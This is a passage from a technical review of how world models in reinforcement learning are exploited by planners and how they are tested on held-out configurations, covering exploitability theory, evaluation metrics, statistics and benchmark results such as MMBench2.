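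Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published world models by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. One of the models, DINO-WM, predicts features from a pretrained image encoder. In the Wall task, the agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round.

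The effect varied widely across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. This variation may explain a disagreement with *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which found that a planner that adjusts actions by gradient descent exploited DINO-WM badly, while the cross-entropy method left almost no gap between predicted and real results. That paper measured the gap in a maze task called PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost none of its solved problems. The method was less robust in the Wall task.

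The failed plans were hard to recognise from the model's output. Tian and colleagues tried to separate them from successful plans by predicted cost and by how unusual the predicted states were. None of these measures scored above 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes sense, since the search had selected every plan because the model predicted it would end at the goal. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In that task, the individual actions were ordinary and only their combination was unusual.

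One remedy is a small second network that takes two consecutive predicted states and infers the total action between them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Much of the problem there came from incorrect position labels in the training data, and retraining on corrected labels gave 82% success.

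### Can a model be good enough to prevent exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation, based on how the model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

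Under this definition, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The difference between them may be small, and a planner may never find the pair.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment gives them all the same return. The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

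At each policy, the proof compares the change in action probabilities that raises the real return fastest with the change that raises the model's return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the model wrongly ranks the policies just before and after it. If the directions instead agree throughout a small region, the two returns must rank policies the same way everywhere, because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities.

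The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent fully observes the state, and that the model and the environment have the same reward function. Under these assumptions, making the model's error very small does not remove all wrongly ranked pairs of policies, and neither does considering only good policies. The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, such as the set of deterministic policies or a planner's list of 1,000 candidates.

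For finite sets of policies, the paper shows only that a guarantee about reward hacking does not carry over to transition models. Reward hacking is the analogous problem with a wrong reward function instead of a wrong transition model. For any finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, there is a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. The paper's counterexample for transition models has three policies: one earns the reward at every step, one never does, and one does so only in the first of two states. Every possible transition model ranks these three correctly. The guarantee therefore fails, but because exploitation is also impossible, this result is less worrying than the main theorem.

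Since tiny reversals rarely matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance c, in which both differences in return must exceed c. It then uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a safe horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a one-step error of at most ε, no reversal larger than c is possible as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + c + √((1 − c)² + 4c/ε)].

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. For ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of one step's full reward (c = 1), the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model ten times more accurate extends it only to about 33 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy.

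No tighter guarantee is possible from ε alone, but most models do better than the guarantee. In the paper's three-state example, where the maximum return is 10, the largest reversals for two exploitable models were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allows up to 8.79 and 8.52. The formula needs a worst-case ε, which nobody can measure from a buffer that omits some actions.

### Repairing a model with preferences

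*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using human judgements to repair world models whose errors a planner can exploit. The method relies on people easily spotting impossible events, such as an agent passing through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. A person sees two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism because a person asked which rollout does the task better might prefer the one that takes a shortcut through the wall.

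Training then adjusts the model to make the preferred transition more probable. The method assumes that the person prefers the first transition with probability 1/(1 + exp(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)), where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-probabilities the model gives to the first and second transitions. Training maximises the probability of the person's actual choices. Developers commonly train reward models for chatbots in the same way, but here the choices train the transition model itself.

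One choice carries little information. Learning a model from scratch took around a million choices to match 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and asks mostly about states where several copies of the model disagree. In a test on mazes, each copy first trained on 500 transitions, and the method then used 1,600 choices:

| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
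|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The percentages are the share of transitions the model predicts correctly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random questions made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions made the choices in place of people, without mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement between copies of the model, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. The remaining errors could still matter. If they were spread evenly, a 20-step plan in the 10 × 10 maze would have a 43% chance of including a wrong transition after the repair, compared with 93% before, and planning favors errors that make a plan look better.

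### Objective mismatch

A model with fewer errors can be worse for planning. Suppose two models of a maze each predict the outcomes of 1,000 combinations of cell and action. The first gets ten wrong, all of which make dead ends look longer than they are. The second gets one wrong, predicting that the agent can walk through the wall beside the exit. An agent that plans with the second model will keep walking into that wall. Researchers call this objective mismatch, because training minimises average prediction error while some errors harm the agent's success more than others.

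Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a different objective. They look for the model whose worst mistake about any policy's return is as small as possible:

minimise over models: max over policies π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|.

The method repeatedly finds where the model's errors are large, collects more real data there and retrains the model. It was tested in five simulated control tasks where the initial data contained few of the difficult situations, such as contact with the ground. In a pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, but the error in the difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. Both errors fell in the other four tasks.

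They then trained policies entirely inside the learned models and ran them in four real tasks. Policies from the new models came close to the best possible return in all four, while policies from conventionally trained models failed in three. This is good evidence that low average error isn't enough, but weaker evidence for the new objective itself, because the two kinds of model also trained on different data. The conventional one learned from an agent seeking reward and the new one from an agent seeking errors, so better coverage alone might explain much of the improvement.

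### Value equivalence

A model may not need to be accurate about everything if only some errors matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts images badly but predicts the return of every policy perfectly. Trying to predict the static would waste the network's capacity.

The value equivalence principle makes this idea precise. Take a set of policies Π and a set V of functions v that give each state a value. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every π in Π and v in V, it gives the correct expected value of

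r + γ v(s′),

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The next state itself can be wrong as long as this number is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the limitation: as the two sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. A small model can therefore be enough for a few policies and still be useless for others.

MuZero, which trains its latent state to predict only rewards, values and moves, is the best-known system of this type. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) links a variant of MuZero's training loss to the value equivalence principle. But the loss uses action sequences from MuZero's behaviour policy, while a planner needs correct values for policies better than the current one.

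*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts the total reward of different policies. The researchers trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks, which were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. Even for the behaviour policy, which generated the training data, the model's predictions were accurate only over short horizons, and the errors grew over the 5 to 10 steps it was trained to predict. The researchers then checked every possible sequence of four or eight actions from sampled states. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions for the policies that the same agents learned later, which are the policies that planning should discover.

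MuZero normally guides its search with a policy prior, a network that suggests likely moves. When He and colleagues removed this guidance so that the search treated all actions equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the prior, planning improved on the prior's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but much less than planning with the true rules did. Besides saving time, the prior seems to keep the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

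These results show that MuZero's training does not achieve value equivalence, even for the policy that collected the data, but they do not refute it as a goal. A new configuration makes the problem harder. If the exit is in the same corner in every training maze, a latent state can leave out the exit's position and still predict every value correctly. When the exit moves, the latent state lacks the information needed to find it. Training the model to reconstruct the image as well would at least favor keeping that information.

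### Ensembles, short rollouts and pessimism

The most common safeguard is an ensemble, which is several models trained from different random starting weights and often on different samples of the data. If the models' errors are independent, averaging the predictions of five models reduces how much the planner overrates its top choice among 1,000 equally good plans from 3.2σ to 1.4σ. But the models learn from the same trajectories and tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the overrating falls only to 3.0σ.

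Disagreement within the ensemble can also indicate missing data, but only if the models generalize differently. If five corridor models all ignore the action, they make the same wrong predictions. The same can happen in a new configuration that looks like an old one. If a block is heavier than before but looks the same, every model predicts the old motion, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the change in mass.

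Short rollouts limit compounding error. DreamerV3's 16 imagined steps, for example, keep the state-distribution error below 0.15 when the one-step error is 0.01. Short rollouts help less when the one-step error is large. If the model predicts an open passage where a new maze has a wall, its first prediction at that point is already wrong. A short rollout also relies on a value estimate for everything after its last step, and that estimate was learned from the training configurations. Replanning after every step has a similar weakness. When the agent hits the wall, it observes that it has not moved, but its new plan will go through the same wall unless the model learns from this or its input shows the wall.

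Pessimism makes the agent avoid states and actions whose outcomes the model can't predict reliably. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe three versions for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward, MOReL ends a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the value estimates of state-action pairs outside the data without measuring uncertainty explicitly.

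In the example with 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, if the planner subtracts twice the standard deviation of each plan's error from that plan's score, the chance that it picks an unfamiliar plan falls from 95% to about 12%. But this penalty can also make the planner reject a good plan. If one unfamiliar plan is better than all the others by 3 units, three times the typical error of a familiar plan, it has only about a 5% chance of beating the best familiar one. In a new maze, the only route to the exit may be unfamiliar, and a pessimistic agent may then avoid it.

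A penalty also depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate. With the heavier block, the ensemble's estimate is low and the penalty is close to zero, so the agent pushes with the old force. The action check by Tian and colleagues would probably also miss a new wall. If the world model predicts smooth movement through the wall, the second network infers the same actions that the planner chose, so there is no mismatch to detect.

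## How a test on held-out configurations is built

Researchers have to run a world model in mazes with moved walls to find out whether it still works there. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the earlier standard as testing an agent in the same environment where it had trained.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2018 that because a simulator's only source of noise is its random seed, the only way to separate training from test data is to use different seeds for each. They scored every agent on 100 test seeds. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates each level from a seed. In the standard procedure, as described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on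 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, and the test levels come from the full range of seeds. Strong model-free agents such as PPO did significantly worse on the test levels in all 16 games.

Those tests scored policies. The same kind of test works for a world model, but it requires more measurements, because the model's predictions can fail while plans made with it succeed, and vice versa.

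### A family of environments

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual Markov decision process as a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)). C is the set of contexts, and S and A are the states and actions that all the environments share. The function M gives each context c its own Markov decision process, with transition probabilities pᶜ(s′ | s, a), rewards and starting states. A context is therefore a configuration, and it stays the same throughout an episode. The paper's example is a website whose visitors' behaviour depends on their age and gender, which the site has to infer from the pages they open.

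The survey instead includes the context in the state, making the full state the pair (s, c), and requires that the probability of moving to any (s′, c′) with c′ ≠ c is zero. The test designer then picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts.

The designer also has to decide whether the observations reveal the full configuration c. If they hide part of it, such as a block's mass, no model could reliably predict how far an unfamiliar block will slide at the first push. A fair test of hidden factors therefore lets the model observe a few interactions in the new configuration before scoring starts. If the model may also update its weights during the test, it has to predict each transition before training on it.

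### Choosing the split

A Procgen seed sets the layout, the colours and the starting positions at once. If a model fails on a new seed, nobody can tell which of these caused the failure. The survey found generators of this kind in 21 of 55 environments. Where the seed is the only control, the designer can choose only how many configurations to train on.

Other environments let the designer set each factor directly. In the survey's example, the training configurations have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. That leaves three kinds of test:

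| Test | Friction, gravity | In a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.7, 1 (if training skipped this value) | A new maze of a familiar size |
| New combination of familiar values | 0.5, 0.5 | Ice and locked doors together, after mazes with one or the other |
| Extrapolation | 0.2, 0.5 | A maze larger than any in training |

*LeMémoire* (2026), which tests planning in simulated worlds with different physics, reports separate results for worlds in range, out of range and with unseen dynamics. Averaging over all three would hide where a model fails. According to the survey, standard methods will probably fail to extrapolate, because the training data doesn't determine what happens at values outside it. Successful extrapolation is therefore strong evidence that a model has learned the rule, but failure is only weak evidence that it has learned nothing general.

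The word "held-out" can refer to different kinds of test. *LeFlow* (2026) trained a planner on 80% of the recorded episodes and tested it on start and goal positions from the other 20%, with almost no loss of success. These were new episodes in familiar environments, so this was a level 2 test. Both conditions used the same frozen world model, so the comparison tested only the planner.

Training and test sets can also overlap. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) trained a world model for a simulated quadrotor drone in a single obstacle layout and tested the resulting policy on five layouts, including the training one. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of flights in the training layout and 89.5% across all five. If each layout came up equally often, its success rate in the four new layouts was about 87%.

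### Changing one thing at a time

If a model predicts well on an expert's walks through the training mazes but badly on random walks through new ones, the change of policy or the change of mazes could be responsible. Testing all four combinations of policy and maze set separates the two causes. Keeping the policy fixed means keeping the same rule for choosing actions, because the same sequence of turns would lead somewhere else in a new maze.

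The image style, the number of steps observed before scoring, the rollout length and the planner's search budget should also stay the same. Difficulty is harder to control. If the new mazes have longer routes, even a planner with a perfect model may fail more often.

Zanatta and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV3-style model in each of four settings: one fixed layout, five fixed layouts, evenly spread random obstacles, and obstacles placed independently at random. They then tested all four models in all four settings. Comparing the models within one test setting is safer than comparing one model's scores across settings, because the difficulty is then the same for every model.

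### What to measure

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses games drawn on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. A model that just copies the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right without predicting any changes, because only about 49 of the 4,096 cells change in an average step.

**Accuracy on the parts that change** removes this problem. If Cₜ is the set of cells that differ between the real frames oₜ and oₜ₊₁, and ô is the model's prediction, then

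accuracy = (1/|Cₜ|) Σ 1[ôₜ₊₁(g) = oₜ₊₁(g)], summed over the cells g in Cₜ,

where 1[·] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Onoda and colleagues apply this formula to each rule of a game separately, in a protocol called MechEval. On its own, the formula misses errors about things that should stay still. When a wall blocks the agent, nothing changes, so a model in which agents walk through walls could still score 100%. They therefore also report the false-edit rate, which is the share of unchanged cells that the model predicts will change.

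**The k-step rollout error** shows how errors build up. The model receives real observations up to time t, then only the recorded actions and its own predictions. The error is

Eₖ = average over t of d(ôₜ₊ₖ, oₜ₊ₖ),

where d is some distance, such as the mean squared difference between pixels. Zanatta and colleagues gave their models one second of real observations before each rollout.

**The gain over repeating the last frame** compares this error with that of a still picture. Researchers often express image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared error. Subtracting the ratio for the still picture from the ratio for the model cancels M:

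gain = 10 log₁₀(MSE of the still picture / MSE of the model).

A gain of 3 decibels means the model has half the error of the still picture, and −10 means ten times the error. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as diverged when the gain is zero or less.

**The action-shuffle ratio** tests for action-ignoring. The tester shuffles the actions among the recorded transitions and computes

ratio = error with shuffled actions / error with the recorded actions.

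Hansen and Wang conclude that a model ignores actions if the ratio is below 1.1. This test works only if the test data contains varied actions. In the corridor where the agent goes right 98% of the time, shuffling changes the action on only about 4% of steps. If the tester can reset the simulator, a better check is to try an action the agent did not take and compare the prediction with the real outcome. Kim (2026) recommends such held-out action substitutions in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*.

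**The planner's return in the real environment**, J, measures whether the model is good enough to act on. To compare tasks with different reward scales, one can use

(J with the model − J of random actions) / (J with the true simulator − J of random actions).

Kim argues that researchers have to evaluate prediction and planning separately. Because of objective mismatch, good predictions don't guarantee good plans, but a planner can also do better than the predictions suggest. On ten unfamiliar tasks, rollouts from Hansen and Wang's model had about 18 times the error of a still picture (a gain of −12.5 decibels). Its planner still scored 0.276, compared with 0.118 for random actions.

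### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance. For returns it is

G = J(training configurations) − J(test configurations),

and for prediction errors the order is reversed, so that a positive gap always means worse results on the test.

A small gap between training and test performance can be misleading. As the survey points out, a random policy does equally badly in both sets, so its gap is about zero. The gap may also be small or negative because the test configurations are easier. In the quadrotor study, the policy trained with independently placed obstacles succeeded in 88% of flights in that setting and 95% with evenly spread obstacles. Its gap of −7 percentage points probably reflects easier layouts. The survey recommends test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

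### Comparisons that give a score meaning

Using a copy of the last frame as the prediction shows how much of a score comes from things that don't move. The true simulator shows the best a model could do. If the planner fails even with the simulator, the problem lies in the search budget or the task. If the environment is partly random, the simulator's prediction error is the lowest to expect from any model on new data.

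When the error is a distance between latent states, comparing the trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture is a useful check, because an encoder with nearly constant output has a low error even if it has learned nothing.

The memoriser baseline takes more work to build. In *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory*, Malato and Hautamäki (2025) train an encoder to compress images, then store the latent state of every recorded image with the action and the next latent state. In the simplest version, the memoriser finds the closest stored state with the same action and returns the state that followed it. For a rollout, it uses that result as the next query. They compared several versions with PlaNet on unseen trajectories from a racing game, Minecraft and Atari. The memorisers predicted about as well as PlaNet overall, and better over 20 steps. A model can therefore predict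 new trajectories well without learning any transition rule.

What the memoriser can predict depends heavily on how it measures similarity. The version that Onoda and colleagues use looks up each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood instead of the whole image. In a maze, that neighbourhood and the action determine whether the agent will move, so such a memoriser could predict movement in mazes that were not in its training data, which one that looks up whole images could not do. A model that beats only the whole-image version may have learned no more than a table of local patterns.

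When outcomes are random, the match rate expected by chance is another reference point. *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) used situations with four possible outcomes and measured how often the model's samples matched the outcome that had occurred, which would be 0.25 by chance. With longer training, this share rose from 0.66 to 0.92 on the training situations but stayed at chance on held-out ones, because the model had memorised which outcome occurred in each training situation.

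### A worked example

Suppose researchers record an expert, who rarely bumps into a wall, walking through 50 mazes. For levels 3 and 4, they instead use a random walker, which is blocked by a wall on 40% of its steps. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each method correctly predicts the agent's next position. All the numbers are invented.

| | Level 1: training walks | Level 2: new expert walks | Level 3: random walks, same mazes | Level 4: random walks, new mazes |
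|---|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copying the last frame | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Whole-image memoriser | 100 | 96 | 62 | 45 |
| Model A | 99 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Model B | 100 | 97 | 64 | 46 |
| Model C | 99 | 98 | 95 | 55 |

At the first two levels, the three models and the memoriser perform almost identically. At later levels, Model A still performs close to the simulator, as a model that has learned the rule of movement should. Model B gets worse along with the memoriser, so there is no sign that it learned more than the recorded transitions. Model C predicts the effects of unusual actions well in the mazes it was trained on but not in new ones. It may have memorised where the walls are, or its encoder may fail to represent new walls correctly.

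A model that scored 99% at level 1 but only 80% at level 2 would have a different problem, probably ordinary overfitting. The memoriser gets 96% at level 2 from the same recordings, so they cover the expert's walks well enough.

One way to summarise the result is to ask how much of the distance between the memoriser and the simulator a model covers:

(model − memoriser) / (simulator − memoriser).

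At level 4, this is 89% for model A, 2% for model B and 18% for model C. The memoriser's 45% in new mazes is only five points above the 40% that comes from predicting no movement at all, as the row for copying shows.

### Counting configurations, not transitions

Suppose model C's 55% at level 4 comes from 20 new mazes with 500 steps each. Treating the 10,000 predictions as independent gives a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10,000) = 0.005. But if the model makes a wrong prediction at a wall, it may repeat the mistake every time the agent comes near that wall, so 500 steps in one maze contain much less information than one step in each of 500 mazes.

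The standard error should be calculated from the average score in each maze. If these 20 averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√20 = 0.045, nine times as large. Recording more steps in the same mazes would hardly reduce it, and halving it would take about 80 mazes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. With n scores in total, a score s for item i in group c, and an overall mean s̄,

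SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same group. In one reading test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For a world model, the groups are the configurations, and with equally many steps in each, the formula gives almost the same answer as averaging by maze.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right grouping depends on how the researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. If the 20 mazes are a sample from many possible ones, the maze is the unit of grouping. If they are the only mazes the agent will ever face, differences between them add no sampling uncertainty.

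Twenty mazes is also a small sample for the usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. The problem is most obvious when a planner solves all or none of the mazes. If it solves all 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while an exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 83% to 100%.

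Testing two methods on the same mazes can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Model C and the memoriser differ by 10 percentage points at level 4. If each score has a standard error of 4.5 points and the tester treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, which leaves the result unclear. But the same mazes are probably hard for both methods. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, taking the difference within each maze reduces the standard error to 2.8 points, which makes model C's advantage clear. These standard errors still apply to only one trained copy of each model. Training several copies from different starting weights shows how much of the difference is due to luck in training.

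### Leakage from the test set

Researchers choose a network's size, learning rate and training time by trying several settings. If they keep whichever works best on the test configurations, the final score is too high. They can instead make these choices using a third set, the development configurations, and use the test configurations only for the final score.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much choosing a model's settings on the test set inflates its score, using 36,000 models trained for image and text classification. In 35 of 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When only one of the compared models was tuned on the test set, 18 of 40 models unfairly moved ahead of a competing model, but when all of them were, only 2 of 40 changed rank.

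Choosing settings on the test set probably inflates scores more in tests on held-out configurations. Fregonara and colleagues drew their training, validation and test data from the same source, so settings that worked on one set usually worked on the others. If the test mazes are larger than the training mazes, choosing settings on the test set can reveal which ones suit large mazes. Small test sets also increase the inflation. With 30 equally good settings and 20 mazes, the best score would be too high by about 0.09 if the errors were independent, and by about 0.04 if they had a correlation of 0.8.

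*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning only in the training setting, with at least five random seeds, and reporting results on different seeds. Zanatta and colleagues chose their models' settings on held-out trajectories from each model's own training setting. This prevents leakage, but it selects for level 2 performance, where models A, B and C look the same. Onoda and colleagues used five games, which they excluded from the final scores, to choose most of the settings for learning during the test. This selects for something closer to the ability they wanted to measure, but it leaves fewer configurations for the final test.

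Different seeds do not guarantee different configurations. A generator that varies only the length of a corridor between 5 and 10 cells has six possible layouts, so a thousand seeds will repeat them. The tester should compare the layouts themselves.

### Too few training configurations

When a model is trained in only one maze, the training data can't show whether a wall blocks movement because of how it looks or because of where it is, since both explanations fit every transition. If the model then fails in a second maze, that failure is weak evidence about its architecture.

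The number of training configurations needed depends on how much varies between them. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to throw a ball into a box whose position depended on the seed, and five training seeds were enough for good results on new positions. When they used five boxes and told the agent which one was the target, the policies overfitted even with 100 training seeds.

A better design repeats the test with, for example, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 training configurations while keeping the total number of transitions fixed. If the level 4 score keeps rising as configurations are added, the shortage of configurations was at least part of the problem. If it levels off far below the simulator's score, the cause is more likely the model or its observations.

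### Encoder failures that look like dynamics failures

Model C's low score in new mazes could come from the encoder. If the encoder represents new walls as familiar ones, the transition model may make wrong predictions even if it has learned the correct rule.

The simplest check is to encode and decode an image without predicting anything. Hansen and Wang's encoder and decoder reached 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks but only 17.3 on unfamiliar ones, or about 120 times the squared error. They then retrained parts of the system on 50 trajectories of random actions from each new task. Retraining the transition model alone improved the rollout gain only from −12.5 to −11.3 decibels, while retraining the encoder and decoder as well raised it to +2.7. The poor predictions on new tasks were therefore mostly due to the encoder and decoder representing the scene badly.

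Image quality is an imperfect measure of an encoder, which can reproduce the background well and still lose a small key. If the simulator gives access to the true state, the tester can train a second transition model directly on positions and walls. If that model works in new mazes and the one trained on images does not, the problem is in perception. The tester can also use an encoder trained on many more kinds of image. Hansen and Wang tried four off-the-shelf encoders, and the best scored about 36.5 decibels on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A transition model trained on its output would receive undistorted input from new configurations.

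## What world models do in configurations they were not trained on

Results on held-out configurations range from reliable planning in unseen mazes to predictions many times worse than using a still picture as the prediction. Success seems to depend mainly on whether the encoder can represent the new scene and whether the factor that changed also varied during training.

### Ten unseen tasks in MMBench2

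The largest test comes from Hansen and Wang. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video, with the action and reward for every step. Its 65,600 trajectories cover 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and arcade games. They were generated by trained experts, experts with noise or altered actions, random actions, and people playing with a keyboard. This variety should help, because a model trained only on expert recordings can learn to make predictions that don't depend on the actions.

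Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters, closely following the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing. The ten come from the same families of environments as the training tasks, but they are a harder test than new layouts because a new task can have new objects, robot bodies and rules, which combines levels 4 and 5. A model that has perfectly learned how the ball bounces in one arcade game may be unable to predict anything that happens in another.

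Hansen and Wang sort the model's failures by where in the system they arise. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. For example, if they redraw a new maze with the walls of a training maze, every rollout starts in the wrong maze. In action marginalisation, the transition model ignores the actions it is given. In a scene divergence, a rollout drifts into something impossible, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. They found this most often in states that the training data rarely covers.

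On the new tasks, the model did badly on every measure of prediction:

| | Ten familiar tasks | Ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality after encoding and decoding | 38.3 dB | 17.3 dB |
| Rollout gain over repeating the last frame | +3.0 dB | −12.4 dB |
| Action-shuffle ratio | 1.59 | 1.12 |

The action-shuffle ratio fell almost to 1.1, the threshold for treating actions as ignored, and was 1.08 on expert recordings from the new tasks. However, the ratio also falls when error rises for other reasons. If shuffling the actions adds one unit of error, the ratio is 2 when the original error is 1, but only 1.1 when the original error is 10. The ratio may therefore understate how much the model responds to actions in the new tasks.

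The 21 dB drop in image quality on the new tasks must come from what the MMBench2 encoder had trained on, not from the new tasks being harder to draw. Four off-the-shelf encoders had not been trained on either set of tasks, and for each of them quality differed by less than 1 dB between the sets. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. Sampling the existing data more evenly across tasks improved predictions on familiar tasks but not on new ones, which would be expected if the data lacked the necessary images altogether.

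Planning scored 0.276 on the new tasks, against 0.118 for random actions, which is harder to explain. Hansen and Wang interpret this as partial transfer. But the same version of the model, with more even sampling, scored only 0.256 on the ten familiar tasks, where random actions scored 0.083. The planner did about as well with a badly distorted scene as with an accurate one. Each score averages only three episodes per task, and the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

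Another possible explanation is that the world model contributed little to either score. The planner takes its first guess from a policy that imitates the recorded actions and receives a written instruction for the task. It searches for only three rounds with 32 candidates each, far fewer than PlaNet's ten rounds of 1,000, so the final plan may stay close to the first guess. Retraining on random actions from the new tasks improved the rollouts, but the planning score fell to 0.228. Testing the imitation policy without the planner would show how much of the 0.276 score comes from the world model.

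### Detecting failures while the model runs

An agent in a new configuration cannot compare a rollout with the real future before it acts. Hansen and Wang therefore looked for warning signs that require only the model itself. Their model generates each new latent state by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps, and they take three measurements:

1. Decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again, and measure how far the result is from the prediction.
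2. Measure how much the model's guess at the finished latent state still changes during the later steps of noise removal.
3. Repeat the prediction with different starting noise and measure how much the results vary.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three measurements, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by how much the scene usually changes per step. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error.

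The correlation is strong, but the sequences come from the 200 training tasks, so this is a level 2 result. Part of the correlation may also come from dividing by motion. Hansen and Wang measure rollout error relative to the error of predicting a still picture, which is almost impossible to beat when little moves, and dividing by a small amount of motion makes the warning signs large in those same scenes. They also tested how well each warning sign picks out diverged rollouts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three warning signs scored between 0.92 and 0.94, while the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. They had a clearer advantage over motion in picking out ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

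The first measurement averaged 3.9 on the ten new tasks and 1.3 on the familiar ones, so it does respond to unfamiliar tasks. It could still miss an error in which the model cleanly redraws a new maze as a training maze, because a picture of a training maze should change little when decoded and re-encoded. Comparing the real camera image with its reconstruction would detect this error more directly, before the model predicts anything.

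### Obstacle layouts for a quadrotor

The quadrotor study by Zanatta and colleagues changes much less at once. In the simulator, only the positions and number of the obstacles differ between settings, so it is a level 4 test without new rules. The drone sees depth images and has to reach a goal in a room with five upright panels. For each of four ways of placing the panels, Zanatta and colleagues first trained a world model on exploratory flights, then trained a policy on its rollouts while continuing to update the model. They also tested every policy with ten panels, a number that none of them had met in training. The table gives the percentage of 200 flights that reached the goal:

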